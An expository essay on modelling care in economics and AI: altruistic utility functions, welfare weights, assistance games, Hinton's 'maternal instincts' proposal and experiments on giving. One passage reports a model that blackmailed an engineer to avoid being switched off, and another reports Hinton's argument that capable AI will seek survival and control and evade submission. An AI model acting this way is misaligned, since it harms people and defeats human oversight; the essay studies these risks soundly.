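# Modelling care as a preference about others: altruistic utility functions, assistance games and welfare weights in artificial agents

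## What is being modelled when an artificial agent is said to care?

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. Both fields usually describe one agent's care for another as a kind of preference. A father who skips lunch so that his daughter can eat ranks "I go hungry and she eats" above "I eat and she goes hungry". An economist writes that ranking as a formula and uses it to predict what else he would give up for her. Computer scientists use similar formulas for machines, but they build the agent as well as describe it. Describing a machine this way leaves open whether it cares about anyone or only holds information about people's interests and acts on it.

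### Preference, utility and reward

An agent prefers one outcome to another if it would choose the first when it could have either. Economists mostly use the word this way, though philosophers often use it for a state of mind. Suppose the agent can compare any two outcomes on a finite list, and that whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Then each outcome can be given a number so that the outcomes the agent prefers get higher numbers. A rule that assigns numbers this way is called a utility function.

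Suppose Maya has £10 and her neighbour Ben has nothing. Maya can keep the money, split it evenly or hand it all over. She would rather split it than keep it, and rather keep it than hand it all over. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0, because only the order counts. Giving meaning to the spacing between the numbers requires looking at her choices between gambles, an approach John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s. If Maya is indifferent between keeping the money for certain and a coin toss between splitting it and handing it all over, the number for keeping it must be exactly halfway between the other two. Her choices between gambles still don't show how a unit of her utility compares with a unit of Ben's. Any model that adds up the good of several people has to get that comparison from somewhere else.

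The even split has the highest number, but we can't tell from that number why Maya chooses it. She may want Ben to eat, dislike being richer than he is, want her neighbours to think well of her, or expect him to return the favour. Each of these motives can produce the same ranking of the three outcomes, and so the same utility function. We can sometimes distinguish motives by changing the choice people face. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the proposal, which leaves both with nothing. Proposers typically offer between a quarter and a half. In the dictator game, the second player can't reject the division, and the average gift falls to about a fifth. Fear of rejection therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the generosity in the ultimatum game.

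A utility function also does not require that anything matter to the agent. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees "prefers" 20 degrees to 15, and one can write down its utility function. The philosopher John Haugeland had this sort of gap in mind when he wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, discusses the remark and describes care as the capacity through which people and projects come to matter to someone at all. Care in this sense is morally neutral, Rousse adds, since drug cartels care about their operations too. Philosophers disagree about which other features separate caring from preferring.

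Economists infer a person's utility function from the person's choices, whereas the designers of a learning machine first write a reward function, a numerical score that the machine is then trained to accumulate over time. A cleaning robot might receive 10 for each room it finishes and lose 1 for each thing it knocks over. Designers commonly multiply later rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.95, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as about 9. Designers now often write only part of the score by hand. Rousse reports the writer Brian Christian's account of how the field moved from hand-coded behaviour to designed rewards, then to learning from demonstrations and from human judgements about which of two results is better. The designers still decide whose judgements to use and what the machine does with them. A reward function describes the training, and the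 trained machine may have picked up unintended habits that scored well during it.

An agent's own payoff is what it gets for itself, before counting any concern for others. If Maya splits the money, hers is £5. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. This can differ from what a person wants, since Ben may want to spend his £5 on cigarettes that leave him worse off. Maya's welfare can also differ from her utility. If she gives from a sense of duty and feels no better for it, the split still has the highest utility for her, because she chose it. The economist Amartya Sen uses "sympathy" for concern that affects one's own welfare, and "commitment" for concern that one acts on whether or not it does.

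### Knowing what someone wants and giving it weight

An agent that acts well on another's behalf needs to understand the other's interests fairly accurately and give them some weight. An agent can understand those interests without giving them any weight. In the models, the weight is a number by which the agent multiplies the other's payoff or welfare when it decides.

Consider a fraudster who telephones a retired woman and pretends to be her grandson in trouble. He has studied her for weeks. He knows that she would do anything for the boy, that banking confuses her, and that she is too embarrassed about this to ask for help. He predicts her wishes perfectly and gives them no weight. Suppose, on some common scale, that the fraud is worth 5 to him and costs her 20. With a welfare weight of w on her losses, he values a successful fraud at

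5 − 20w

and walking away at 0. At w = 0 he goes ahead. At w = 0.1 he still goes ahead, since 5 − 2 = 3. He stops only when w is above 0.25.

His knowledge of her affects his chance of success, not that comparison. Suppose a clumsy caller succeeds one time in ten and a well-informed one nine times in ten. If he puts no weight on her welfare, being well-informed raises his expected gain from 0.5 to 4.5. As long as that weight is below a quarter, learning more about her makes him more dangerous to her.

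The opposite failure is more familiar in families. A devoted nephew gives his aunt's welfare the same weight as his own, but sells her house because he is sure she would be happier living near him. He estimated the move's value to her at +10, when it was actually −10. More knowledge would have helped her, because he already gave her welfare equal weight.

An artificial agent has already behaved much like the fraudster. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), an interview transcript, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a model that had access to emails suggesting that an engineer might switch it off and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him. Such blackmail works only if the blackmailer guesses correctly what the victim most wants to keep secret. The model may have given the engineer's interests some weight,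 but not enough to stop it from making the threat. Testing how well a machine can tell what people want therefore doesn't establish whether it will act for their good.

### Three families of model

The oldest of the three families is the altruistic utility function, which comes from economics. In its simplest form, the agent maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's payoff. Suppose a gift costs the agent 4 and is worth 10 to the recipient. If w is 0.5, giving changes the agent's utility by −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1, so it gives. It would do so for any w above 0.4, so an economist who observes many such choices can estimate w. Economists disagree about whether the weight should apply to what the recipient gets or to how the recipient ranks it.

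An assistance game models a human and a machine that share one reward function, which only the human knows. The machine must infer what the human wants from her actions. A kitchen robot might start with even odds on whether its owner wants tea or coffee. If people who want tea reach for the teapot nine times in ten, and people who want coffee do so one time in ten, the robot should raise its estimate for tea to 90 per cent when she reaches for the teapot. The robot has no payoff of its own to weigh against hers, so the designer has already fixed how much her interests count, and the remaining difficulty is estimating accurately what she wants.

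Designers use welfare-weighted objectives for the many artificial agents that affect more than one person. The agent multiplies each affected person's welfare by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. A rule that combines many people's welfare or preferences into one ranking is called a social welfare function. Suppose one policy gives three people welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 6. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher total, 21 to 18. If the designer triples the weight on the third person, who does badly under the first policy, the second has the higher total, 30 to 23. The ranking changes because the designer has made a different judgement about how much each person should count, even though the welfare figures are the same.

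### Hinton's proposal

These models interest people other than specialists because some expect machines to become more capable than the people they serve. Hinton is one of them. He received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and he left Google in 2023 and began to warn in public about the risks of AI. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported his argument that a capable AI system will soon adopt the subgoals of staying in existence and gaining more control, because both help with almost any other goal. Hinton expects attempts to keep such a system submissive to fail because it will be clever enough to get round them. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more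 intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

He told Zhao he thinks the baby manages it because evolution built a great deal into the mother: she cannot bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and she also genuinely cares about it. A designer who wanted to copy these traits would have to decide which ones matter. A machine rewarded only for ending the crying could sedate the baby, whereas one that gave weight to the baby's welfare would have to find out why it was crying.

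Hinton repeated the proposal in a 2026 talk in Toronto. He wanted AI systems to "care more about us than they do about themselves" and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. Read as a formula, that is a welfare weight above 1 on human beings. In October he made the case again at the Starmus festival in Tenerife and addressed the worry that a machine able to rewrite its own code might delete its concern for people. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports his answer that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries and still not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

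Suppose the machine gives the baby's welfare a weight of 2. If it keeps its concern, it gets 5 for itself and the baby gets 10, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25. If it deletes the concern, it gets 8 and the baby gets nothing, for a total of 8, so deletion is a bad choice by the machine's current weight. This is a sound reason to expect a sufficiently large weight to last, provided the machine judges changes to itself by its present objectives. But the argument doesn't explain how to give the machine that weight in the first place, and by the same reasoning, a machine that starts with a weight of zero has no motive to acquire a positive one.

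The usual objection is that nobody has shown how to do it. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that Hinton himself did not see how to do it technically, but thought it critical that researchers look for a way. More than a year later, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) still described the proposal as theoretical. Others object to the aim itself. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told Egan that this was the wrong framing and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, preferred collaborative relationships between people and machines to trying to instil human values.

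*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes an early, very small attempt to build an agent that cares about others. It simulates a world in which a few people get thirsty, the water is sometimes poisoned, and a learning agent can either bring water or earn reward at a task of its own. Balogh first proves that if neither the agent's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the thirsty person, the agent learns the same behaviour whichever events are labelled as harm. Concern for the person therefore has to come from outside the agent's objective. Balogh supplies it with a fixed list of harms, a learned measure of how much harm an action would lead to, and a veto on actions that score too badly. He chose a veto because, if the agent's own reward can grow without limit, it will eventually outweigh any fixed penalty for harm.

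With these protections in place, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The guarantees hold only for worlds where the designer has listed the relevant features beforehand, and Balogh did not test an agent more capable than its teacher. He also has not shown in general whether an agent able to remove the mechanism would choose to keep it, which is the question Hinton's comparison with mothers was meant to settle.

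## How do economists put one person's welfare into another's utility function?

Suppose Ann has 10 units of money and can give any part of it to Ben, who has nothing. Economists have proposed several utility functions for someone in Ann's position. Some of them predict the same gift, and their predictions differ only when Ann's or Ben's circumstances change.

### A weight on the other person's utility

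The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote down the first of these formulas in 1881. He was studying how two people settle the terms of a contract, and he wondered what would happen if they were not entirely selfish. If P is one bargainer's utility and Π is the other's, he suggested that the first bargainer, in calm moments, tries to maximise

P + λΠ

Here λ is a welfare weight, which Edgeworth called the coefficient of effective sympathy. As both parties' weights rise, the range of contracts they might settle on narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. Edgeworth thought he could add two people's utilities because he believed pleasure was measurable. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, which he assumed was equal for everyone. Most later economists kept the formula but gave up that unit.

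To apply it to Ann, we need to know how utility depends on money. A common choice is the natural logarithm, written ln, which rises more and more slowly, so that going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from 4 to 8. With a welfare weight of 0.5, Ann's utility is

ln(own) + 0.5 ln(Ben's)

Once she has given g units, giving a little more lowers her utility from her own money at a rate of 1/(10 − g) and raises her utility from Ben's at a rate of 0.5/g. She stops when the two rates are equal, at g = 3.33. For any weight w she gives 10w/(1 + w), which is 2 units at w = 0.25 and an even split at w = 1. Without the logarithm, her utility would be her own money plus half of Ben's. Each unit she gave would then lower her utility by 1 and raise it by only 0.5, so she would give nothing.

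Some economists put other people into utility functions around 1900 but "did nothing with them", Gary Becker wrote in *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974). Becker used the idea to make predictions about families and charity. In his model, a person's utility depends on her own consumption and on some characteristic of another person, such as his standard of living, which she can pay to change. Becker adds what the other person already has to her own income and calls the sum her social income. She behaves as if she could divide the whole sum between the two of them.

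Who holds the money at the start therefore makes no difference to the final split, as long as Ann still gives something. If Ann starts with 8 and Ben with 2, the sum is still 10 and she still wants Ben to end up with 3.33, so she gives him 1.33. If Ann starts with 6 and Ben with 4, he already has more than she would choose for him, and he keeps his 4 because she can't take money from him.

Becker's model also implies that a giver's gifts can rise proportionally faster than her income. Suppose Ann's income rises from 8 to 12 while Ben's stays at 2. She wants Ben to have a third of their combined income, which is now 14, so she raises her gift from 1.33 to 2.67 to bring him to 4.67. Her gift doubles when her income rises by half because Ben's income did not grow and she makes up the whole difference. The same model covers envy. If Ann's utility falls when Ben does well, she may spend money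 to make him worse off.

Becker's best-known prediction is about selfish people who live with an altruist. According to *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005), if the head of a household cares about the other members and gives money to all of them, even the most selfish member does best by maximising the family's total income. Suppose Ann has 8, Ben has 2, and Ann gives Ben enough to bring him up to a third of their total. Ben can do Ann a favour that costs him 1 and earns her 3. This raises the total from 10 to 12 and Ben's share from 3.33 to 4, so he helps her even though he doesn't care about her at all. The result can fail when the family's choices affect things that Ann can't make up for with money, such as how much free time each of them has.

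### What the weight applies to

These examples use Ben's money as a measure of his welfare. This causes no problem if Ben wants more money and Ann agrees that it is good for him. But suppose Ann has decided to spend 3 units on Ben and must choose between groceries and a concert ticket. Ben would prefer the ticket, but Ann thinks he should eat better.

If Ann is a paternalistic altruist, she has preferences about what Ben receives, so she buys him groceries even though he would rather have a ticket. A non-paternalistic altruist includes Ben's own ranking in her utility function and buys him the ticket. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, distinguish two kinds of non-paternalistic altruism. When Ann and Ben go out to dinner, Ann might count only Ben's enjoyment of his own meal, or she might count everything that he thinks makes the evening better,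 including his pleasure in seeing her enjoy hers. Simon, Saari and Keller prefer the wider version because it describes more accurately what Ben wants. The decision analysts David Bell and Ralph Keeney had argued for the narrower one, on the grounds that the wider one counts Ann's enjoyment twice and makes the calculation circular when both people care about each other.

All these versions need a way to compare Ann's utility with Ben's, and many economists doubt that this is possible. Simon and colleagues reply that their models need the comparison only within one person's preferences. Ann's 0.5 measures how much she would give up for Ben, and other people need not agree that Ben's welfare should count for half.

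### Warm glow and the crowding-out test

In Becker's model, a donor who cares only about what a charity achieves values a pound given by the government as much as a pound of her own. So the model predicts that if the government taxes her £1 and passes it to the charity, she will give exactly £1 less, which economists call complete crowding out. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) recounts field studies that found donations fell by much less.

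Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, proposed that people also give because of social pressure, guilt or sympathy, or simply because they want a "warm glow". In his model of impure altruism the gift enters the donor's utility function twice, once through what the recipient ends up with and once in its own right. In the extreme case of a giver who has only the warm glow, Ann's utility is

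ln(own) + 0.5 ln(gift)

If Ben starts with nothing, his total equals Ann's gift. This Ann therefore gives 3.33, the same amount as the Ann who cares about Ben, so an observer watching her divide the 10 units couldn't tell which Ann she is.

The crowding-out test distinguishes the two motives by moving 2 units from Ann to Ben before she chooses her gift. If Ann is a pure altruist, she still wants Ben to have 3.33, so she cuts her gift by the full 2 units, to 1.33. If she is a warm-glow giver, she gets no satisfaction from the 2 units someone else moved. She divides her remaining 8 in the same proportions as before and gives 2.67. Her gift falls only because she is poorer, and by a third of the transfer. If she has both motives, with a weight of 0.25 on each logarithm, her gift falls from 3.33 to 2.21, a drop of 56 per cent of the transfer.

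Gary Bolton and Elena Katok ran a test of this kind in 1998. In one version the giver started with $18 and the recipient with $2, and in the other they started with $15 and $5. Gifts fell by about 74 cents for each dollar shifted from giver to recipient. Most laboratory experiments have found incomplete crowding out, but estimates range from zero to 100 per cent, and in one experiment the result depended on how the researchers described the transfer to participants.

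Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues explain why the estimates should vary. Once Ben has plenty from other people, a little more does him less good, so Ann's wish to help him has less influence on what she gives. Her warm glow depends only on her own gift, so it doesn't weaken as others give more. An impure altruist should therefore react almost like a pure altruist when others give little, and more like a warm-glow giver when they give a lot. They also point out that economists designed the theory of impure altruism to fit incomplete crowding out, so further evidence of it supports the theory only weakly. The theory also predicts that crowding out declines as others give more, which it wasn't designed to fit.

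To test it, they paired each participant with a real child, between 1 and 12 years old, whose home had had a serious fire. The American Red Cross would spend the participant's donation on books for that child, and only the experimenters also contributed. As predicted, crowding out fell from 97 per cent when the experimenters gave little to 82 per cent when they gave more. But the warm glow was weak, and its estimated weight was on average less than a twentieth of the weight on the child's books. About 9 per cent of participants gave only for the glow, and the others divided roughly equally between pure and impure altruists. Donors have an unusually strong reason to care about the result when the money helps a single child who has just lost a home, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues do not claim that donors to every kind of charity are like this.

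### Inequality, efficiency and the worst off

None of these givers would turn down free money, but responders in the ultimatum game often reject an offer below a fifth of the total. Someone who puts a positive weight on the other player's payoff has even less reason to reject such an offer than a selfish person does.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained such rejections in 1999 with a dislike of unequal outcomes, which economists call inequity aversion. In a game of two people, Ann's utility is

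own − α × (Ben's lead, if he has more) − β × (Ann's lead, if she has more)

Economists often call α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Suppose Ben's envy parameter is 0.6 and Ann proposes to keep 8 of the 10 units and give him 2. Accepting is worth 2 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.6 to him, less than the 0 he gets by rejecting. An offer of 3 is worth 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6, so he accepts it.

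When Ann divides the money and Ben has no say, only her guilt parameter, β, matters, at least until they are level. At β = 0.6, her utility while she is ahead is 0.4 times her own money plus 0.6 times Ben's. Each unit she gives raises it by 0.2, so she keeps giving until both have 5. At β = 0.4, each unit she gives lowers her utility by 0.2, so she gives nothing. She gives half whenever β is above 0.5 and nothing whenever it is below, so except at exactly 0.5 the formula cannot account for a person who gives 2 or 3 units. A penalty that grew faster as the gap widened could account for such a person. The formula also implies that Ann's concern for Ben changes sign, since his gains raise her utility while she has more than he does and lower it once he has more. Computer scientists have since built the same formula into learning agents.

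Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found people in their experiments who accepted inequality when it made the total larger. Their 2002 model combines a person's own payoff with a measure of how well the group does:

(1 − λ) × own + λ × [δ × smallest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

Here λ is the weight on the group, and δ determines how much the group's result depends on the smallest payoff. When Ann divides 10 units, the total is 10 whatever she does, so only concern for the smallest payoff can make her give. If λ = 0.6, she splits the units equally when δ = 0.8 but keeps them all when δ = 0.5.

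The two models predict different choices when Ann can help Ben without giving anything up. Suppose she can choose between 5 units each and 5 for herself and 9 for Ben. If she has Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, she chooses 5 each for any positive α, because Ben's lead would bother her. If she has Charness and Rabin's preferences, she chooses 9 for Ben as long as δ is below 1, because the total is higher and nobody has less. Charness and Rabin also allow her to care less about Ben if he has more than she does or has behaved badly.

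| Ann's utility function | Gift when Ann has 10 and Ben 0 | Gift when Ann has 8 and Ben 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism, weight 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Warm glow only, weight 0.5 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Both motives, weight 0.25 each | 3.33 | 2.21 |
| Inequity aversion, β = 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion, β = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Charness and Rabin, λ = 0.6, δ = 0.8 | 5 | 3 |

In the fourth row, Ann dislikes being ahead, and she also cuts her gift by the full 2 units. Complete crowding out therefore rules out a warm glow, but it does not show that Ann puts a fixed positive weight on Ben's welfare.

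### Is giving consistent enough to have a utility function?

All of these formulas assume that a person's giving is consistent enough for some utility function to describe it. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested this by having 176 economics students divide tokens with an anonymous partner. In a typical task, a student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to the student if kept and 2 points to the partner if passed on. The researchers varied the number of tokens and their value to each side between tasks, so that students had to give up more in some tasks than in others for each point their partner received. Most students faced eight tasks, and the last group faced eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the researchers paid out one task chosen at random.

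GARP stands for the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if a person's choices show that she prefers A to B, she must not choose B on another occasion when she could have had A with something to spare. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, worth 3 points each if she keeps them and 1 if she passes them on, and she passes on 35. She gets 15 points and her partner gets 35. Then the values swap, and she passes on only 5 tokens, which gives her 35 points and her partner 15. Each time, she could have had the other result with points left over. If more points are better, no utility function fits both choices. If a person's choices never break the axiom, some well-behaved utility function fits them.

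Of the 176 students, 18 broke this axiom or a stricter version of it, and for most of them a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation. Only three had serious violations. To check whether the test was easy to pass, Andreoni and Miller also simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78 per cent broke the axioms in the eight-task version and 95 per cent in the eleven-task version.

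The students were consistent in different ways. Forty, or 23 per cent, kept everything in every task. Another 14 per cent always gave both sides equal payoffs, and 6 per cent passed each token to whoever got more points from it, which maximises the total. The other 57 per cent followed none of these rules exactly. After the researchers assigned each of them to the nearest rule, 47 per cent of the whole sample were classed as selfish, 30 per cent as equalising payoffs and 22 per cent as maximising the total. When a token was worth the same to both sides, students gave away 23 per cent on average. With the formula ln(own) + w ln(Ben's), that average corresponds to a weight of about 0.3, but few students behaved like the average.

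The logarithmic formula also fails in another way. An Ann who has it always passes on the same share of her tokens, however much they are worth to Ben. The students on average passed on 37 per cent when a token was worth four times as much to the partner, and under 9 per cent when it was worth four times as much to themselves. Andreoni and Miller therefore fitted a more flexible function,

(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

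where a measures selfishness and ρ measures how readily the person trades one payoff for the other. When ρ is 1 and a is one half, only the total matters. As ρ becomes very negative, only the smaller payoff matters, and the logarithmic formula is the case in between where ρ approaches 0. The researchers estimated both numbers separately for the students who were near each rule but did not follow it exactly. With those estimates, a person near the equal-payoff rule would pass on 38 per cent of her tokens when they were worth the same to both sides, and 32 per cent when they were worth three times as much to Ben, since he would then need fewer of them to keep up. A person near the total-maximising rule would go from 28 per cent to 78.

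Andreoni and Miller also looked for spite. In the last session, 34 students faced fixed divisions of tokens, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for the partner, and chose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Lowering the value cost both sides money. The students chose the full 10 cents in 88 per cent of cases, but eight students lowered it at least once, mostly when they were far behind, as Fehr and Schmidt's envy parameter predicts. However, no utility function of the usual shape could account for all the choices made by four of these eight.

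The experiment supports the economists' method more than any particular formula. It also provides little evidence of why the students gave. Their partners started each task with nothing, so a pure altruist and a warm-glow giver could have made identical choices throughout. The preferences may also depend on the setting as much as on the person. Andreoni and Miller mention two other studies with stricter anonymity, in which people gave only 9 and 15 per cent on average. They conclude from their own results that altruism is rational in the sense of being consistent, but whether it is also a form of self-interest is a separate dispute.

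### Altruism as a response to what the other person wants

Another problem is that a welfare weight has no meaning until someone has chosen the units in which to measure Ben's utility. Suppose all we know about Ben is that he prefers more money to less. Then ln(Ben's) and the plain amount of money he has both represent his ranking correctly, because both go up when he has more. If Ann's weight is 0.5, she gives 3.33 when her utility function uses ln(Ben's). She gives 8 when it uses the plain amount, so that her utility is ln(own) + 0.5 × Ben's. Neither Ben's preferences nor her weight has changed, and his choices among sums of money don't determine which units to use.

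Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, model altruism without a welfare weight. They describe Ann by a function that takes any ranking of outcomes Ben might have and returns the ranking Ann chooses by when she deals with a Ben who has those preferences. They define one person as more altruistic than another if Ben would rather have the first person choose for him, whatever his preferences and the options on offer. This definition uses only rankings and choices, which an observer could in principle see.

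To define altruism, Dziewulski and Woźny start from Ann's core preferences, the ones she would follow if nobody else were affected. Her choices among outcomes that Ben is indifferent between reveal these preferences. Ann is altruistic if she is at least as altruistic as someone who has the same core preferences and always follows them. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that this definition is equivalent to the Pareto principle. If Ben's ranking and Ann's core preferences both favour one outcome over another, Ann chooses that outcome over the other, and she departs from either ranking only when the two conflict. Among altruists with the same core preferences, the more altruistic one departs further from them.

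This definition is easy to satisfy. Even a completely selfish Ann counts as altruistic, because she never goes against her core preferences and so never breaks the Pareto principle. She also counts as antagonistic under the mirror-image definition. Dziewulski and Woźny accept both results. Their definition is more useful for comparing how altruistic people are than for deciding who is altruistic.

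Measuring altruism by the size of gifts has a weakness, because a large gift is evidence of altruism only to someone who knows what the recipient wants. Suppose Ann divides 10 units of money between herself and Ben, who slightly dislikes having less than her but strongly dislikes having more. With an envy parameter of 0.5 and a guilt parameter of 2, his utility is 5 if they split the money equally, −5 if he gets nothing and −10 if he gets all of it. If Ann wanted above all to hurt him, she would give him everything. Dziewulski and Woźny think such recipients are rare, since the estimates they cite suggest that few people have a guilt parameter above 1. But they prove that gifts increase with altruism among altruists and with antagonism among antagonists.

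The new definition also separates caring about how money is divided from caring about what Ben wants, which the older formulas do not distinguish. In the logarithmic formula, the warm-glow version and both fairness models, Ann's utility depends on amounts of money, so her ranking stays the same whatever Ben wants. Dziewulski and Woźny classify anyone like that as egocentric or paternalistic. Suppose Ben finds charity embarrassing and would rather receive 2 units than 3.33. Under the logarithmic formula, Ann still gives him 3.33. If she is an altruist in the new sense and her core preference is simply to have more money, she must prefer giving 2, because that suits them both. An observer could test for this difference by changing what Ben wants, without changing what anyone has, and seeing whether Ann's choice changes.

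However, the framework assumes that Ann knows Ben's ranking exactly. It also leaves out anything Ben might do in return, so it does not cover reciprocity or two people who care about each other.

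## What happens when two agents care about each other?

In the examples so far, only Ann's care for Ben has mattered. Now suppose Ben also cares about Ann, and each cares about everything that makes the other better off, including the other's concern for them. If Ben enjoys his dinner, Ann is pleased, Ben is pleased that she is pleased, and so on without end. Each person's utility depends on the other's, so it seems we can't work out either one without first knowing the other.

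### Solving the regress

Let v_A stand for what Ann's own payoff is worth to her, before any concern for Ben, and v_B for what Ben's is worth to him. Ann gives Ben's utility a weight of a, and Ben gives hers a weight of b:

U_A = v_A + a U_B

U_B = v_B + b U_A

These are two equations with two unknowns, so we can solve them together. Putting the second into the first gives

U_A = v_A + a v_B + ab U_A

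Ann's utility appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives

U_A = (v_A + a v_B) / (1 − ab)

and, in the same way, U_B = (v_B + b v_A) / (1 − ab). If both weights are 0.5, v_A is 4 and v_B is 2, Ann's utility is 5/0.75 = 6.67 and Ben's is 4/0.75 = 5.33.

Following the regress one step at a time gives the same answer. If Ann and Ben start by counting only their own payoffs, their utilities are 4 and 2. Once each takes account of the other, their utilities rise to 5 and 4, then to 6 and 4.5, then to 6.25 and 5. An effect that passes from Ann to Ben and back is multiplied by ab, which is a quarter here, so the increases shrink towards zero.

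Simon and colleagues use weights that add up to 1, so that each person's utility is partly their own value and partly the other's utility. With weights of a half on each, Ann's utility is 3.33 and Ben's is 2.67. These are weighted averages of their own values, 4 and 2, so they can't grow without limit. The method fails only if both people put all their weight on the other, because then both equations reduce to Ann's utility being equal to Ben's. Simon and colleagues also answer Bell and Keeney's complaint about circularity by showing that solving the two equations together makes the endless calculation unnecessary.

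If the weights don't have to add up to 1, the product ab determines whether the answer makes sense. The table keeps v_A at 4 and v_B at 2.

| Ann's weight on Ben's utility | Ben's weight on Ann's utility | Product | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 30.5 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 16 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no solution | no solution |
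| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2.67 | −3.33 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |

When each person puts a weight of 2 on the other's utility, the equations have a solution, but in it both people are better off when their payoffs fall, even though they like their own payoffs and each other. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) quotes the economist David Pearce's explanation of why this is absurd. If Ann's own payoff falls by 1, her utility falls by 1, which lowers Ben's by 2, which lowers hers by another 4. The falls keep growing, so no sequence of reactions would bring the two of them to the solution's utilities of −2.67 and −3.33.

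Ann's weight can be above 1 as long as Ben's is small enough, because the size of a weight depends on the units, as in the one-sided case. If we measure Ben's utility in units half as large, his numbers double, Ann's weight halves and Ben's weight doubles, but the product of the two weights stays the same. A machine that gave people's utility a weight of 2, as in the earlier illustration of Hinton's proposal, would fit this model only if people gave the machine's utility a weight below a half.

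In the last row of the table, Ann loves Ben and Ben resents her. The signs are sensible, but *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) points out that such a solution is unstable when the product is below −1. If either person slightly misjudges how the other is doing, their reactions swing further and further from the solution.

### Does Ann care about Ben's utility or his payoff?

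As long as ab is below 1, dividing by 1 − ab multiplies all of Ann's utilities by the same positive number. It doesn't change their order. Ann therefore ranks outcomes exactly as she would if her utility were

v_A + a v_B

which is the utility of someone who cares only about what Ben gets for himself. With a weight of 0.5, that Ann would be at 5 instead of 6.67, but she would make all the same choices. How much Ben cares about Ann also has no effect on what she chooses. With two people and these linear formulas, an observer who sees only choices can't tell whether Ann cares about Ben's utility or only about his own payoff.

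A third person can separate the two. Suppose Ann cares about Ben, Ben cares about Carl, Carl cares only about himself, and both weights are 0.5. If Ann cares about Ben's utility, hers is

v_A + 0.5 v_B + 0.25 v_C

because a gain for Carl makes Ben better off, which matters to Ann. If she cares only about Ben's own payoff, the last term disappears. Now offer Ann the chance to give up 1 so that Carl gains 6. In the first case the offer is worth −1 + 0.25 × 6 = 0.5 to her and she accepts. In the second it is worth −1 and she refuses. She might also accept because she is fond of Carl herself, so the observer would need to check whether she stops helping Carl once Ben has fallen out with him.

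The solved formula can make Ann look better informed than she is. Heifetz and colleagues describe a similar trio in which one person may not know that the third exists. That person only has to see how well her friend is doing, even though the formula has a term for the third person.

### More than two people

With more people, it is easier to put the weights in a square table, or matrix. Each row of the matrix W lists the weights one person gives to everyone else's utility, with zeros on the diagonal because nobody's utility appears in their own equation. If u is the list of utilities and v the list of values people put on their own payoffs, then

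u = v + Wu, so (I − W)u = v and u = (I − W)⁻¹v

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When the echoes die out, the inverse equals I + W + W² + W³ and so on. W contains direct concern, W² contains concern that passes through one other person, like Ann's for Carl, and later terms contain longer chains.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such a system gives everyone a single, well-behaved utility function over what each person consumes. He used what mathematicians call a dominant diagonal. Roughly, once we have chosen suitable units for everyone's utility, the weights in each row must add up to less than 1, ignoring minus signs. In symbols, there must be positive numbers h, one for each person, such that for every person i

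h_i > the sum over everyone else j of h_j × |w_ij|

For weights of 2 and 0.25, we can use 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben, since 3 is more than 1 × 2 and 1 is more than 3 × 0.25. Heifetz and colleagues describe the two-person version as requiring both weights to be below 1 in size, but if we can choose the units, it is enough for the product of the weights to be below 1 in size.

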